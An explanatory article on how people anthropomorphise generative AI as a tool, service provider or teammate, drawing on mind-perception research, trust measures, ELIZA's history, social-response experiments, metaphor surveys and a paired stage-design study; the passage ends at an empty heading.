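# How users anthropomorphise generative AI as a service provider or as a teammate

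## What it means to treat an AI as a tool, a service provider or a teammate

Generative AI is software, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that produces text, images or other material in reply to a request. Some users treat it as a tool, which they operate and answer for. Others treat it as a service provider, which fulfils their requests but does not share the goal or the decisions. Still others come to see it as a teammate, which makes its own contributions to a goal it shares with the humans. Because service providers and teammates are normally people, seeing software in either role usually involves some anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics, such as intentions, feelings or a personality, to something that is not human.

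A marketing employee at a regional railway needs a slogan to fill the half-empty evening trains. If she treats the chatbot as a tool, she gives it a line she already has, asks it to cut the line to six words, and then asks for synonyms for "late". She decides every step and checks each result, much as she would with a spell-checker, and it doesn't occur to her that the chatbot might object.

On another day she writes a brief asking for ten slogans for evening trains, with no puns. She still sets the goal but leaves the system to decide how to reach it, as she would with an outside agency. She checks the slogans against the brief and picks one, but she does not expect the system to tell her if the brief itself was a bad idea.

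Or she describes the problem, leaves the brief open and asks the chatbot what it makes of the empty trains. It suggests that the trouble is the fare, not the publicity. She argues with it, and gives up a favourite line because it points out that the line resembles a competitor's. In this teammate role, the goal can change, and she and the chatbot object to and check each other's work. She may well say "we" when she presents the result.

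The software can be identical in all these cases, and in each her manager will hold her responsible if the slogan turns out to belong to someone else. The amount of back-and-forth doesn't show which role she has given the software either, since a customer can send a supplier's draft back eight times without treating the supplier as a colleague.

### Seeing a mind in the software

Mind perception is the part of anthropomorphism that concerns mental capacities. It has two dimensions. Perceived agency is the capacity to plan, decide and pursue goals that people attribute to the AI, and perceived experience is the capacity to feel and sense that they attribute to it. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), the source of this division, reports surveys in which visitors to a website compared 13 characters, two at a time, including a baby, a frog, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable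 robot named Kismet. Each survey dealt with a single question, and 18 of the questions concerned mental capacities. The wording is given in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The agency questions included which character was more capable of making plans and working toward a goal (planning) and which was more capable of restraining its desires, emotions or impulses (self-control). The experience questions included which character was more capable of feeling hunger, physical or emotional pain, or joy.

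Respondents rated the characters almost as if mind were a single quantity. One factor, experience, accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings, and a second, agency, for only 8%. Some capacities, including consciousness and thought, belonged almost equally to both. But agency mattered for moral judgement. The more agency respondents perceived in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). Perceived experience was only weakly related to punishment (0.22), but it predicted reluctance to harm a character more closely than agency did. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience. These correlations are rough because there were only 13 characters, though the contrast is large.

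Researchers have since asked people such questions about AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked participants four of them about the systems they use daily, each answered on a sliding scale. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) had participants rate how far large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, possess each of 40 capacities, from having intentions and remembering things to feeling tired.

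Agency is the dimension that matters for the teammate role. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* that people are unlikely to feel part of a team with a system that seems merely to produce outputs. Users have to see it, at least to some minimum degree, as pursuing goals and making decisions. The argument doesn't require them to believe that it feels anything. Attig and colleagues also note that people respond socially even to machines without human-like features, and that natural language strengthens this tendency.

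### Trust, and acting on it

A person can see a good deal of agency in a system and still not trust it. Trust also has a cognitive and an affective part. Cognitive trust is the judgement that a partner is competent and reliable, and Attig and colleagues' questionnaire item "the agent was dependable" comes close to measuring it. Affective trust is the sense that a partner cares about one's interests. *Working With AI* (Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, 2026) asked people how far they agreed with a statement closer to affective trust, "I believe that the AI is acting in my best interests". The railway employee may be quite sure that the chatbot can write a short, clean line without believing that it cares whether the evening trains fill up.

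Reliance, unlike trust, means acting on the AI's output. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they have to infer trust from what people report. Somebody may rate a chatbot as untrustworthy in a survey and then paste in its answer unread ten minutes before a deadline. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the two separately. They used a single rating question for trust and, in a follow-up study of 604 people, observed whether participants went along with the model's answers in fact-finding tasks.

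Trust calibration, meaning how well a person's trust matches the system's real reliability, matters for the work because neither trust nor reliance is good or bad in itself. If a chatbot gets nine facts in ten right, a user who expects all ten to be right trusts it too much, and a user who expects only five to be right trusts it too little.

### The role on the label and the role in the user's head

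Role presentation is the label a company, manager or experimenter gives the AI. Role perception is the role a person believes the AI has. Asana and Microsoft have positioned their AI agents as teammates, according to *Teammate or tool?*, Hoffa's profile of the Purdue University psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson, but their customers may or may not see the agents that way. When Hoffmann and colleagues described an AI to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate, the two groups rated its role almost alike.

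Users' view of an AI's role can also change without any label. In an experiment with 345 participants, *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?* compared ordinary keyword search, AI-written summaries and a conversational agent as ways of searching for products. The interface design changed how people saw the system's role.

### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument over whether AI is "really" a tool or a teammate mixes up questions that have separate answers. *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate* tries to separate them. Ten researchers wrote the paper for BritCHI 2026, a human–computer interaction conference held in London in November. RC Trust, the German research centre where two of them work, summarises it in *Tool or Team-Mate?* The paper proposes a way to think about these questions but reports no new experiments.

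The functional question is which tasks a system performs, which decisions it supports and how independently it operates. The experiential question is how people perceive and deal with the system, for instance whether they treat it as a colleague. "Experiential" here refers to the user's experience of the AI, not to the "perceived experience" of mind perception, which is the capacity for feeling that a user attributes to the AI. The normative question is what role the system should be allowed to play, who stays accountable and how much control humans should keep.

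Testing whether the chatbot can spot a slogan that resembles a competitor's would answer the functional question, and interviewing the employee would answer the experiential one. The railway would still have to decide separately who should sign off the campaign.

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the debate, traces the case for calling AI a tool to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and others. They argue that words like "teammate" diminish what humans contribute through their responsibility and creativity, and that the metaphor tempts designers to imitate people instead of exploiting what computers do differently. This argument and a survey in which users describe their chatbot as a partner can both be right, because the argument concerns how designers should build these systems and where responsibility should lie, while the survey describes what users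 feel.

Separating these questions does not resolve all the disagreement. Whether calling an AI a teammate leads people to hand over responsibility is an empirical question, and it links the experiential question to the normative one. Critics in the same review also object to the use cases that supporters of the tool view rely on to illustrate and test it.

Blaming an AI as if it were a person can cost a victim money. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as mock jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself, and 36% of them blamed the AI. Under American law, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot bear fault or pay compensation. After the researchers explained this, the jurors divided the fault again, and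 they often moved the AI's share to the user or even to the victim. They did so in 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting. Even the low figure is troubling, because in many American states a victim with a larger share of the fault recovers less.

Both "tool" and "teammate" may be misleading terms. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) examines proactive AI agents, which do some of their work without waiting for a request, and argues that each word carries an assumption about the organisation around them. "Tool" implies that nothing fundamental needs rethinking, while "teammate" presumes that humans and agents can work as equals within the same structures. Neither assumption fits an agent that starts work unasked but cannot be held accountable for it.

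### How researchers measure a role

The simplest way to find out whether people see an AI as a tool or a teammate is to ask them. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote seven statements for each role, such as "The AI is a useful tool" for the tool and "The AI and I together form a social unit" for the teammate, and participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5. Participants also placed the AI on a single scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The researchers used both methods because nobody had established whether the roles are opposite ends of one dimension or two separate dimensions.

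The results suggest that seeing an AI as a tool and seeing it as a teammate are two separate perceptions. Among the 150 or so participants who had read about an AI, the tool rating averaged above 4 and the teammate rating 2.6, while the single scale averaged 29. If tool and teammate were opposites, a high score on one rating would mean a low score on the other, and the correlation would be near −1. It was −0.21, so differences in one rating accounted for only about 4% of the differences in the other.

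A person can rate an AI highly as both a tool and a teammate because the tool item is about useful results, while the teammate item is about forming a social unit with the AI. People often see human colleagues in both ways. The single scale hides such cases, because a mark at 50 could come from somebody who agrees strongly with both descriptions or from somebody who accepts neither. Separate ratings have a weakness too. Almost anyone who likes the software will agree that it is "a useful tool", so a high tool rating may reflect approval as much as a belief about the AI's role.

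Attig and colleagues built a more elaborate instrument, the Teaming Perception Scale. It has nine statements, answered from 1 to 6, in three groups:

- Team: for example, "The agent and I were a team."
- Self: for example, "I supported the agent."
- Partner: for example, "The agent supported me."

A companion questionnaire, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, covers how the partner behaved during a single piece of work, such as whether it kept the user informed and used information the user shared. Both questionnaires have a second version that replaces "the agent" with "the person", so researchers can compare human and artificial partners on the same items.

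The researchers tested the scales in three studies with a total of 409 people. In one, 94 students played the card game Hanabi with a human, with a program that followed rules drawn from human play, and with a program that had taught itself the game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Hanabi players cannot see their own cards and depend on each other's hints. The students learned what kind of partner they had played with after the games but before the questionnaire. On the Team statements, the human averaged 4.7, the rule-following program 4.4, and the self-taught program, whose moves were harder to read, 2.8. On the whole scale, scores for the human and the rule-following program did not differ reliably. A program with no conversation or personality therefore produced nearly as strong a sense of teaming as a human did, even when the players knew it was a program.

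The Self statements worked badly. Students rated their own cooperation at about 4.6 whoever the partner was, which suggests that the statements measured students' good opinion of themselves more than anything about the game. Players were also unsure how to answer one of the Partner statements, that the agent "put aside its goals in favor of me". Answers to the Self statements were more consistent with one another in the second study, in which 182 people checked facts with versions of a chatbot and had more freedom in how much effort to put in. The researchers left the teaming scale out of the third study, of 133 drivers who used Tesla's trip planner, because they thought the planner had too little agency for anyone to feel part of a team with it.

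None of these instruments has a rating for the service provider role. Someone who treats a chatbot as a contractor can only indicate this through the tool items or by marking a point on the line, so studies that use only these measures will tend to count such people as tool users.

### Who accepts which role

Cardon and Marshall (2024), in *Can AI Be Your Teammate or Friend?*, surveyed 787 full-time working adults about their comfort with AI in humanlike roles. More active users were comfortable with many of these roles, including teammate and performance coach, while less active users were not. Using AI may make people more comfortable with such roles, or people who are already comfortable may use AI more; a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. People can also be comfortable with AI in a role without believing that it already fills that role.

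*Shifting Roles, Evolving Relations*, a paper for the 59th Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, drew on users' accounts of their experiences to identify two views of generative AI, as a tool and as a partner. Both views depended on the task, the style of interaction and trust that changed over time, so it is doubtful that people can be permanently sorted into tool users and partner users. Harris-Watson told Hoffa that everyday people usually react negatively to the idea of an AI teammate, which she connects with fears for their jobs and their worth as workers. Her impression is compatible with the survey if she talks mostly to light users, but the two may also concern different questions, namely whether people could work with an AI and whether they want their employer to call it a colleague.

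## Why people respond to software as if it were a person

People treated software as a person decades before it could do a colleague's work. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly rephrases a patient's statements as questions. ELIZA had no way of representing what a sentence meant, yet Weizenbaum later wrote that people quickly became emotionally involved with it. The term "ELIZA effect" now refers to the tendency to read understanding into a program's words. In the 1990s, Douglas Hofstadter gave the example of a naive customer who thinks a cash machine is grateful because it displays "THANK YOU".

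### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the program's method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program scanned the sentence word by word for keywords and found "you". It then tried the templates for that keyword. One of them matches any sentence in which "me" comes somewhere after "you", and it split this sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A rule for building the reply dropped the opening words and put "hate" between "What makes you think I" and "you", which produced "What makes you think I hate you". The program would have handled "bore" or "envy" in the same way, because the rule did not depend on the verb's meaning.

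A few additions made the replies look less mechanical. Weizenbaum (1966) ranked the keywords, because the first one in a sentence is often not the most important. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and a reply triggered by "I" would only repeat the complaint. People who say "everybody" usually have somebody specific in mind, so he ranked that word higher, and the program asked who in particular the user was thinking of. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program could print a filler such as "Please go on". It could also return to something the user had typed earlier, because it stored reworked copies of sentences in which "my" was the highest-ranked keyword.

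This last trick produced the most impressive line in the conversation that Weizenbaum published. Early on, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here. When she types the single word "Bullies" much later, the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come. The program had found no keyword in "Bullies" and printed a stored sentence instead, but the reply reads like a therapist connecting two parts of a patient's life. Every other reply in the conversation responds only to the line just before it, as Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, so any further continuity comes from the reader.

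### What is known about ELIZA's users

In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they found an original printout of ELIZA in Weizenbaum's archives at MIT, with nearly complete code and an early version of the DOCTOR script, and got the program running again. Researchers can therefore check Weizenbaum's account of how simple the program was against the code itself.

There is much less evidence about the users. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many, or what they had been told beforehand. He proposed experiments on the question, but never carried them out. Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for this kind of research, on how people interpret what a machine prints, according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024).

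Even the published conversation is not a plain transcript. In *Weizenbaum's secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) compared it with a March 1965 version in the MIT archives. The woman hopes to get along with her father in the archive version and with her mother in the published one. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation.

The most famous story about ELIZA concerns Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and, he wrote in 1967, knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum took this as proof of how well the program kept up its illusion. The story rests on his own account, though Berry and Ciston also heard from someone who had worked with him in the 1980s and said the secretary had introduced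 them to ELIZA. In August 2024, Berry and Ciston added that they were now fairly certain of her name.

Weizenbaum's 1967 account doesn't give her reason. *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* (Smithsonian Magazine, January 2026) adds that she wanted to continue in private. That is plausible, but it wouldn't show that she thought the program understood her, since people also dislike having their boss watch them write a diary. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has objected to the story because, in her view, he treated it as evidence of the woman's stupidity and missed the human need behind it.

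There is another reason to doubt that ELIZA's users believed it was a person. Weizenbaum told first-time users of DOCTOR to think of a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never drop the role. If they did drop it, the replies quickly got worse. Some of what looked like anthropomorphism was therefore people playing along as they had agreed to. They were also pretending to talk to a service provider, since a psychiatrist listens and asks questions but leaves patients to run their own lives.

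Weizenbaum thought that users supplied the understanding themselves. If a psychiatrist hears about a boat trip and says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that he has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Users made the same kind of assumption about the program. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, thought that all conversation depends on such assumptions. People treat each other as competent until something goes badly wrong, and when a reply makes little sense, they look for a way to make sense of it. In his earlier experiments, people asked questions, received random yes-or-no answers, and were often satisfied with the advice. On this view, the ELIZA effect can occur without anyone holding a false belief. Shrager also regards it as a product of ordinary interpretation rather than an abnormal error.

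The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions they knew would confuse ELIZA. People do something similar today when they reword a request until a chatbot gets the answer right, and they can do so whether they see the chatbot as a tool, a contractor or a colleague. The ELIZA effect by itself does not determine which of these roles they give it.

### Social habits that need no belief

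Clifford Nass and his colleagues offered a more general explanation in 1994, called "computers are social actors". They held that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, meaning out of habit and without considering whether the rules fit. A computer triggers the habit by using words, responding to what the user does and filling a role that people used to fill, such as teaching. When asked, the same people say that computers have no feelings and should not be treated as human.

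In the politeness experiment, participants worked through a lesson on a desktop computer, which then tested them and praised its own teaching. Afterwards they rated how well the computer had done, some on that same computer and others on a different computer or on paper. Those who rated it on the same computer gave kinder ratings.

The experiment relies on people's tendency to criticise work less when they are speaking to the person who did it. A guest who finds the soup too salty may tell a friend so but tell the cook that it was delicious. If the participants' ratings had reflected only what they thought of the lesson, they would have been the same wherever the participants entered them. The difference suggests that the participants were being polite to the computer, even though they would have denied that it had feelings.

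Related experiments found that people apply other social rules to computers. People did more work for a computer that had earlier helped them than for one that had not. They also rated a computer tutor with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships. E.-J. Lee tested the "mindless" part of the claim in 2010 with a computer that flattered its users. They liked it better than one that made neutral comments, but they became suspicious of its claims and more often dismissed its answers. The suspicion disappeared when Lee gave people a second task to do at the same time, as one would expect if the social response is automatic and the doubt takes effort.

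When researchers repeated early experiments about 30 years later, they found that people no longer responded to desktop computers with the social behaviour of the 1990s. One possible reason is that people have grown used to computers and learned separate habits for dealing with them, in which case they should also stop thanking chatbots in time. Another is that a desktop computer now seems to have little agency compared with newer technology, in which case there is no reason for the social response to chatbots to fade while they keep improving.

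Nass and his colleagues were not writing about service providers and teammates, but their account implies that the role follows from the situation more than from the user's character. A chatbot that takes an order and returns ten slogans resembles a shop counter, and people will use counter manners. One that objects to the brief resembles a colleague at a meeting. The same person should then switch roles as the interface changes, which fits the product-search experiment in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*

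The theory also requires the user to perceive the machine as the source of the words, not as a channel for somebody else's. Hong and Sundar found in 2011 that people using cloud software judged it with the companies behind it in mind and paid less attention to the machine in front of them. Most chatbots also run on a company's remote servers. A user who attributes ChatGPT's answers to OpenAI is dealing with a service provider, while one who attributes them to ChatGPT itself could see it as a teammate.

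### Knowledge, control and company

Mindless habit is a poor explanation for why only some users of the same machine anthropomorphise it. In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory to account for such differences.

One factor is knowledge. People know from their own experience what being a person is like, and they readily draw on this knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar that acts. They can correct this first impression with what they know about machines, if they know enough and make the effort. Another factor is the wish to predict and control one's surroundings, which the theory calls effectance. Suppose the railway employee who wanted a slogan for her evening trains keeps getting puns after forbidding them. "It loves puns" is a poor explanation of how a language model works, but with it in mind she knows to check the next batch for puns.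 The third factor is the wish for company. People who lack human contact have more reason to find it in a machine, and Miriam Weizenbaum thought her father had overlooked something similar.

These factors differ in which role at work they favour. Ready knowledge of people favours neither, because contractors and colleagues are both people. The wish for control should lead users to treat the chatbot as an agent with intentions, which helps them predict what it will do. This wish best fits the service provider role, in which the user learns the supplier's habits and makes the decisions. The wish for company should draw people towards the teammate role, in which user and chatbot are a "we" with a shared goal. Someone who works alone from home should therefore be more inclined to treat a chatbot as a teammate than someone using the same chatbot for the same task in a busy office.

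Knowledge is the factor that fits worst with what is known about chatbot users. If people relied on the human model only because they lacked a better one, those who used AI most should be the least drawn to humanlike roles for it. In Cardon and Marshall's survey, however, more frequent users were more comfortable with those roles. This doesn't refute the explanation, because people can be comfortable with AI in a humanlike role without believing it is humanlike, and frequent use may teach them what to type without teaching them how the system works.

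### Politeness and personas as a technique

Users may also treat a chatbot as a person because they expect this to improve its work. The Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use software, came across this explanation while watching professionals and students use ChatGPT for everyday tasks. In *The 4 Degrees of Anthropomorphism of Generative AI*, Gibbons sorts their behaviour into courtesy, reinforcement, roleplay and companionship, which differ in how much emotional connection they involve and how much practical purpose they serve.

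Courtesy means greeting the AI and saying "please". Gibbons compares it to the polite but brief way people treat a shop assistant or a taxi driver, so it belongs with the service provider role. Of the degrees of anthropomorphism, it is the hardest to explain by the user's purpose. One man greeted ChatGPT at the start and said goodbye at the end, but when the researchers asked him why, he didn't know. This fits Nass's argument that people apply social rules to computers without thinking.

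Reinforcement means praising a good answer or scolding a bad one. A woman designing a survey told ChatGPT it had done a "pretty good job" before making her next request. She wanted the system to remember that she liked the tone. Other participants noticed that ChatGPT returned their praise, which made the work more pleasant.

In roleplay, the user asks the chatbot to take on a role. One participant asked it to act as a senior project manager before requesting a presentation outline. Another, who needed a marketing plan, changed the role from "marketing specialist" to "marketing expert", assuming an expert would do better. Gibbons notes that nobody had technically confirmed that such roles improve the answer. Participants had learned the technique from sources such as YouTube, or had worked out their own rules from requests that happened to go well.

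Gibbons takes companionship, in which people rely on the AI as an emotional being, from research by Hannah Marriott and Valentina Pitardi, not from the ChatGPT sessions. Marriott and Pitardi surveyed users of AI companions and observed a forum for Replika, a companion app. Those users valued relief from loneliness and a partner who was always available and kind. Because the four degrees combine findings from two different groups of people, they don't show that somebody who starts by saying "please" to a chatbot at work will end up attached to it. Gibbons also doesn't say how many people took part, so the degrees are useful as descriptions but can't show how common each one is.

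The functional explanation mostly predicts that users will treat AI as a service provider. A user who chooses between a specialist and an expert is acting like a customer hiring someone. She should drop the persona once she learns it makes no difference, whereas the man who says good morning would presumably carry on. She would treat the chatbot more like a teammate only if arguing with it produced better work than giving it orders. Even then, asking it to act as a critical colleague doesn't mean she believes it is one. A persona in a prompt is a label like one an employer might attach, except that the user has written it herself.

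### What generative systems add

Chatbots now give people far more to respond to than ELIZA did in 1966. ELIZA had a crude form of first-person speech, printing lines such as "I am sorry to hear you are depressed", and its stored sentences passed for memory. A generative system can speak fluently in the first person while defending a choice or admitting a mistake, and it can refer to something the user decided last week if the product keeps a record of past conversations. It can also joke, which is harder to imitate with templates because a joke has to fit what the other person has just said. Many systems also display intermediate steps before an answer, which looks like somebody thinking a problem through.

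These cues should have different effects. Showing steps and defending a choice suggest planning, so they should mainly raise perceived agency and favour the teammate role. Jokes and apologies suggest feelings, and they may make a chatbot pleasant company without making it more of a teammate, since a good waiter also jokes and apologises. Memory may matter more for the teammate role, because colleagues share a history that a customer and a call centre usually lack.

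People responded socially to ELIZA even though it had hardly any of these cues, which is a reason not to give any of them too much credit. The rule-following Hanabi program that Attig and colleagues tested is another reason for caution. It did not converse, but players could interpret its moves, and that may have been enough in a game that forces partners to cooperate. No game rules force people to cooperate with an office chatbot, so its speech and memory may matter more.

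### Whether talk shows belief

People who call a chatbot "he", thank it or say "we" may seem to be revealing what they think it is. An experiment with a simulated reconnaissance aircraft tested this. In it, 44 people worked in pairs, and each pair carried out missions with a synthetic pilot, a software agent that served as the third member of the team. The researchers recorded when participants spoke of the pilot as a person and when as an object, then compared this with the team's performance and with questionnaires on how far participants trusted and anthropomorphised the pilot.

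Personifying talk, in which participants spoke of the pilot as a person, was unrelated to how much they trusted it or how humanlike they found it. However, the more participants used objectifying talk, the less trustworthy and the less human they found the pilot. Neither kind of talk was related to how well the team performed.

Over time the two human roles became more alike in how much they personified the pilot, and their trust in it also converged. The researchers conclude that people personify machines in speech to make communication easier. "He's turning" is quicker to say than an accurate description of what the software is doing, and once one person says it, the other tends to follow. This could also explain why only the objectifying talk was informative. If people use personal language by default because it is convenient, it reveals little about them, but someone who avoids it may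 have a reason.

The experiment had only 22 teams, so it could have missed a weak link between personal language and belief. Still, it is a good reason not to infer the chatbot's role from the pronouns a user chooses. If the railway employee says "we came up with this", she may consider the chatbot a teammate, or she may just have found the shortest way to describe what happened. If she says "the thing spat out ten slogans", it is safer to conclude that she doesn't consider it a teammate.

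### The metaphors Americans choose

People can express more about how they see AI through a comparison than through a pronoun. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. They recruited about 1,000 people a month, with some gaps, between May 2023 and August 2024, in samples that matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. The researchers sorted the nearly 11,800 usable metaphors into 20 groups, partly with software and partly by hand.

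| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | no clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | no clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | less common |
| Assistant | 8% | more common |
| Computer | 7% | less common |
| Teacher | 3% | more common |
| Friend | 2% | more common |
| Thief | 0.5% | no clear trend |

No group for teammates or colleagues emerged. The closest work role was the assistant, and respondents who chose it wrote about delegating tasks to somebody useful who sometimes makes mistakes, which is a fair description of a service provider. The question was about AI in general rather than a specific piece of work, so people who regularly debate their work with a chatbot had no particular reason to mention it. Still, the American public evidently did not readily compare AI to a teammate in those months.

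The researchers measured anthropomorphism by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as human. On this measure, anthropomorphism rose by 34% over the period. Separate scores for warmth rose by 41%, and those for competence fell by 8%. The rise in anthropomorphism as chatbots spread suggests that familiarity does not quickly weaken social responses, although 16 months is a short time compared with the 30 years between the desktop experiments.

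The scores should be read with caution because they depend on wording and may miss the point of a remark. Among the researchers' own examples, "Shoddy thief" has a positive warmth score, while a comparison to a friend who can't get up and leave has a negative one. A human metaphor also doesn't prove that the person who chose it sees a mind in the software, since the question required a comparison and "assistant" comes easily to mind. The trends are more informative than any single score because the same faults applied in every month.

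The metaphors were modestly related to trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and the scores for warmth, competence and anthropomorphism raised this to 21%. Warmth and competence predicted trust about as strongly as use did, and anthropomorphism predicted it less strongly. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it little, while those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more. Each person answered only once, so trust may have shaped the metaphor rather than the reverse. Respondents also gave their metaphor just before the trust questions, so writing "thief" may have made their next answers harsher.

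Groups that saw AI as more human did not always trust it more. Older people and people of colour chose more human metaphors than younger and white respondents did, and they also trusted AI more. Women and non-binary people chose more human metaphors than men, but women trusted AI less. Women's metaphors were also less warm and less competent on average, and someone who pictures AI as cold or incapable has little reason to rely on it.

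## People creating together with a generative AI

The metaphor survey of Americans concerned AI in general, but people who have just made something with an AI can say more exactly what part it played. Researchers were collecting such accounts before ChatGPT. In 2019, Matthew Guzdial and colleagues published a study of an AI-driven editor for video game levels and listed four roles in the study's title: friend, collaborator, student and manager. The roles differ in who directs whom, since a student takes instructions and a manager gives them. Some users saw the AI as a creative partner that gave them ideas and improved their experience of the work.

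Most such research has looked at one person working with one AI. A second human may change the AI's role, because each person then has somebody else to argue with and ask for an opinion. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined this in *When Teams Embrace AI* by having people write prompts in pairs.

### Nine pairs and a poem

The participants were 18 Chinese students and recent graduates, ten women and eight men. Most had trained in art or design and three were dancers, but none had worked professionally in stage design or knew much about generative AI. The researchers paired them at random and gave each pair a two-hour online workshop. The task was to produce at least five sketches or reference images for a stage design that drew on Dylan Thomas's poem "Do Not Go Gentle into That Good Night".

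The pairs made their images with Midjourney, which generates pictures from typed descriptions. They could also use ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, the model it launched with in late 2022. The study appeared in May 2024 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. It gives no date for the workshops, but they must have taken place some time before, so the participants were judging systems several generations older than those of late 2026.

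Each workshop began with a warm-up game in which the pair practised writing prompts. Then they designed the stage, generating as many images as they liked and choosing five. Usually one person typed and shared their screen while the other made suggestions. Midjourney and ChatGPT are hard to reach from mainland China, so some participants controlled another computer remotely. When the connection failed, a researcher typed for them. Afterwards a researcher interviewed each participant separately for 20 to 30 minutes about what the AI and their partner had contributed.

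Two researchers separately labelled the interview passages relevant to their research questions, without a fixed list of categories. They then compared their labels, settled disagreements and grouped related labels into themes. One researcher charted each pair's prompts and results from the screen recordings. Four pairs had worked out a plot before making images for it, while five had started from a theme or a central image. The findings about roles and trust come mostly from the interviews, so they depend on how people described the session afterwards.

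### One AI, several roles

Most participants saw the AI as a tool because, they said, it could not join their discussions, grasp emotional nuance or take part in decisions. One pair who wanted a rock-and-roll look typed "Rock", and Midjourney drew a stone. They tried "Rock music", got guitars, and gave up. A current chatbot can ask which kind of rock the user means, so this reason for calling AI a tool is now weaker. Better language skills do less to address the complaint about decisions, because users choose whether to let the AI take part in them.

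Han and colleagues also conclude that some participants saw the AI as a passive service provider and others as an active teammate. Each label comes from a single person. An industrial design student called the AI a service provider and himself a commissioner. Another described it as a teammate and a vital member of the group. Other people's labels included secretary, listener and designer.

The man who spoke of a service provider also called the AI a time-saving tool, a design student whom he instructed, and a neutral third party on the team whose feelings nobody had to worry about. In the last description, he gave the AI a place on the team because he saw it as unable to feel. A human teammate may be hurt when the others throw out a drawing, so people are slower to criticise it.

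Two men who used ChatGPT together in a workshop saw it differently. One compared it to a consultant colleague who helps when the humans run out of ideas. The other considered it a tool that could not actively join the discussion. They had argued over the design, and neither could persuade the other, so they used ChatGPT to turn their ideas into stories, compared the stories and reached an agreement. Both had seen the same screen for two hours, so the situation, which explains a good deal in Nass's theory, does not by itself explain why their views of the AI differed.

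Eighteen interviews can show that such views exist and why people hold them, but they provide almost no evidence of how common a view is. If one person in a random sample of 18 held a view, its share of the population could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 27%. If one person in ten held a view, there would still be a 15% chance that nobody in such a sample did. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through social media and their own contacts. Partners who spend two hours together also influence each other's opinions.

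### The human partner came first

Han and colleagues found that participants informally ranked their partner's ideas above the AI's, even when the aim was inspiration. This seems odd at first, since people also wanted the software to surprise them. One man said he would not bother with it if it gave him nothing beyond what he had typed. When Midjourney drew a broken moon that nobody had requested, the pair liked it and put the picture in their final selection.

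People sometimes saw value in the AI's unexpected output only after another person explained it. One woman thought a set of Midjourney images had the wrong mood for the poem until her partner described what she saw in the first image. The woman said she would probably have dismissed the whole set if she had been working alone. Another participant wanted a human to interpret the poem next time because ChatGPT's text could not represent his feelings, an objection that better writing would not resolve.

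Trust followed a similar pattern. People asked their human partner whether the AI's output was good, and trusted it if it matched what the humans thought. One said he would find the results more reliable if somebody checked them with him. These remarks are about cognitive trust, which researchers have measured in controlled comparisons of human and AI partners but did not measure here.

The participants also kept the deeper discussion for each other. They asked for their partner's view before finalising a prompt and again when the images appeared. But one participant complained that he and his partner had spent too much of the workshop discussing how to use the tool and too little discussing the creative content.

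The set-up favoured the human partner over the AI. The researchers encouraged both partners to share their ideas aloud and whoever was typing to listen to the other person, whereas the AI responded only when somebody typed a prompt. The partners also shared a first language but wrote their prompts in English. Han and colleagues suggest that having a human partner reduced how much people relied on the AI, but the study cannot show that it lowered the AI's standing, because it had no comparison group in which people did the task alone with the AI.

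The participants' actions fit the ranking less well than their statements did. The researchers noticed that participants tended to follow the AI's suggestions and missed chances to explore the task further. In the interviews, participants reflected that they should not rely on the AI's content. They may have sincerely put the human first and still used the picture that was already on the screen.

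### Moving between two working states

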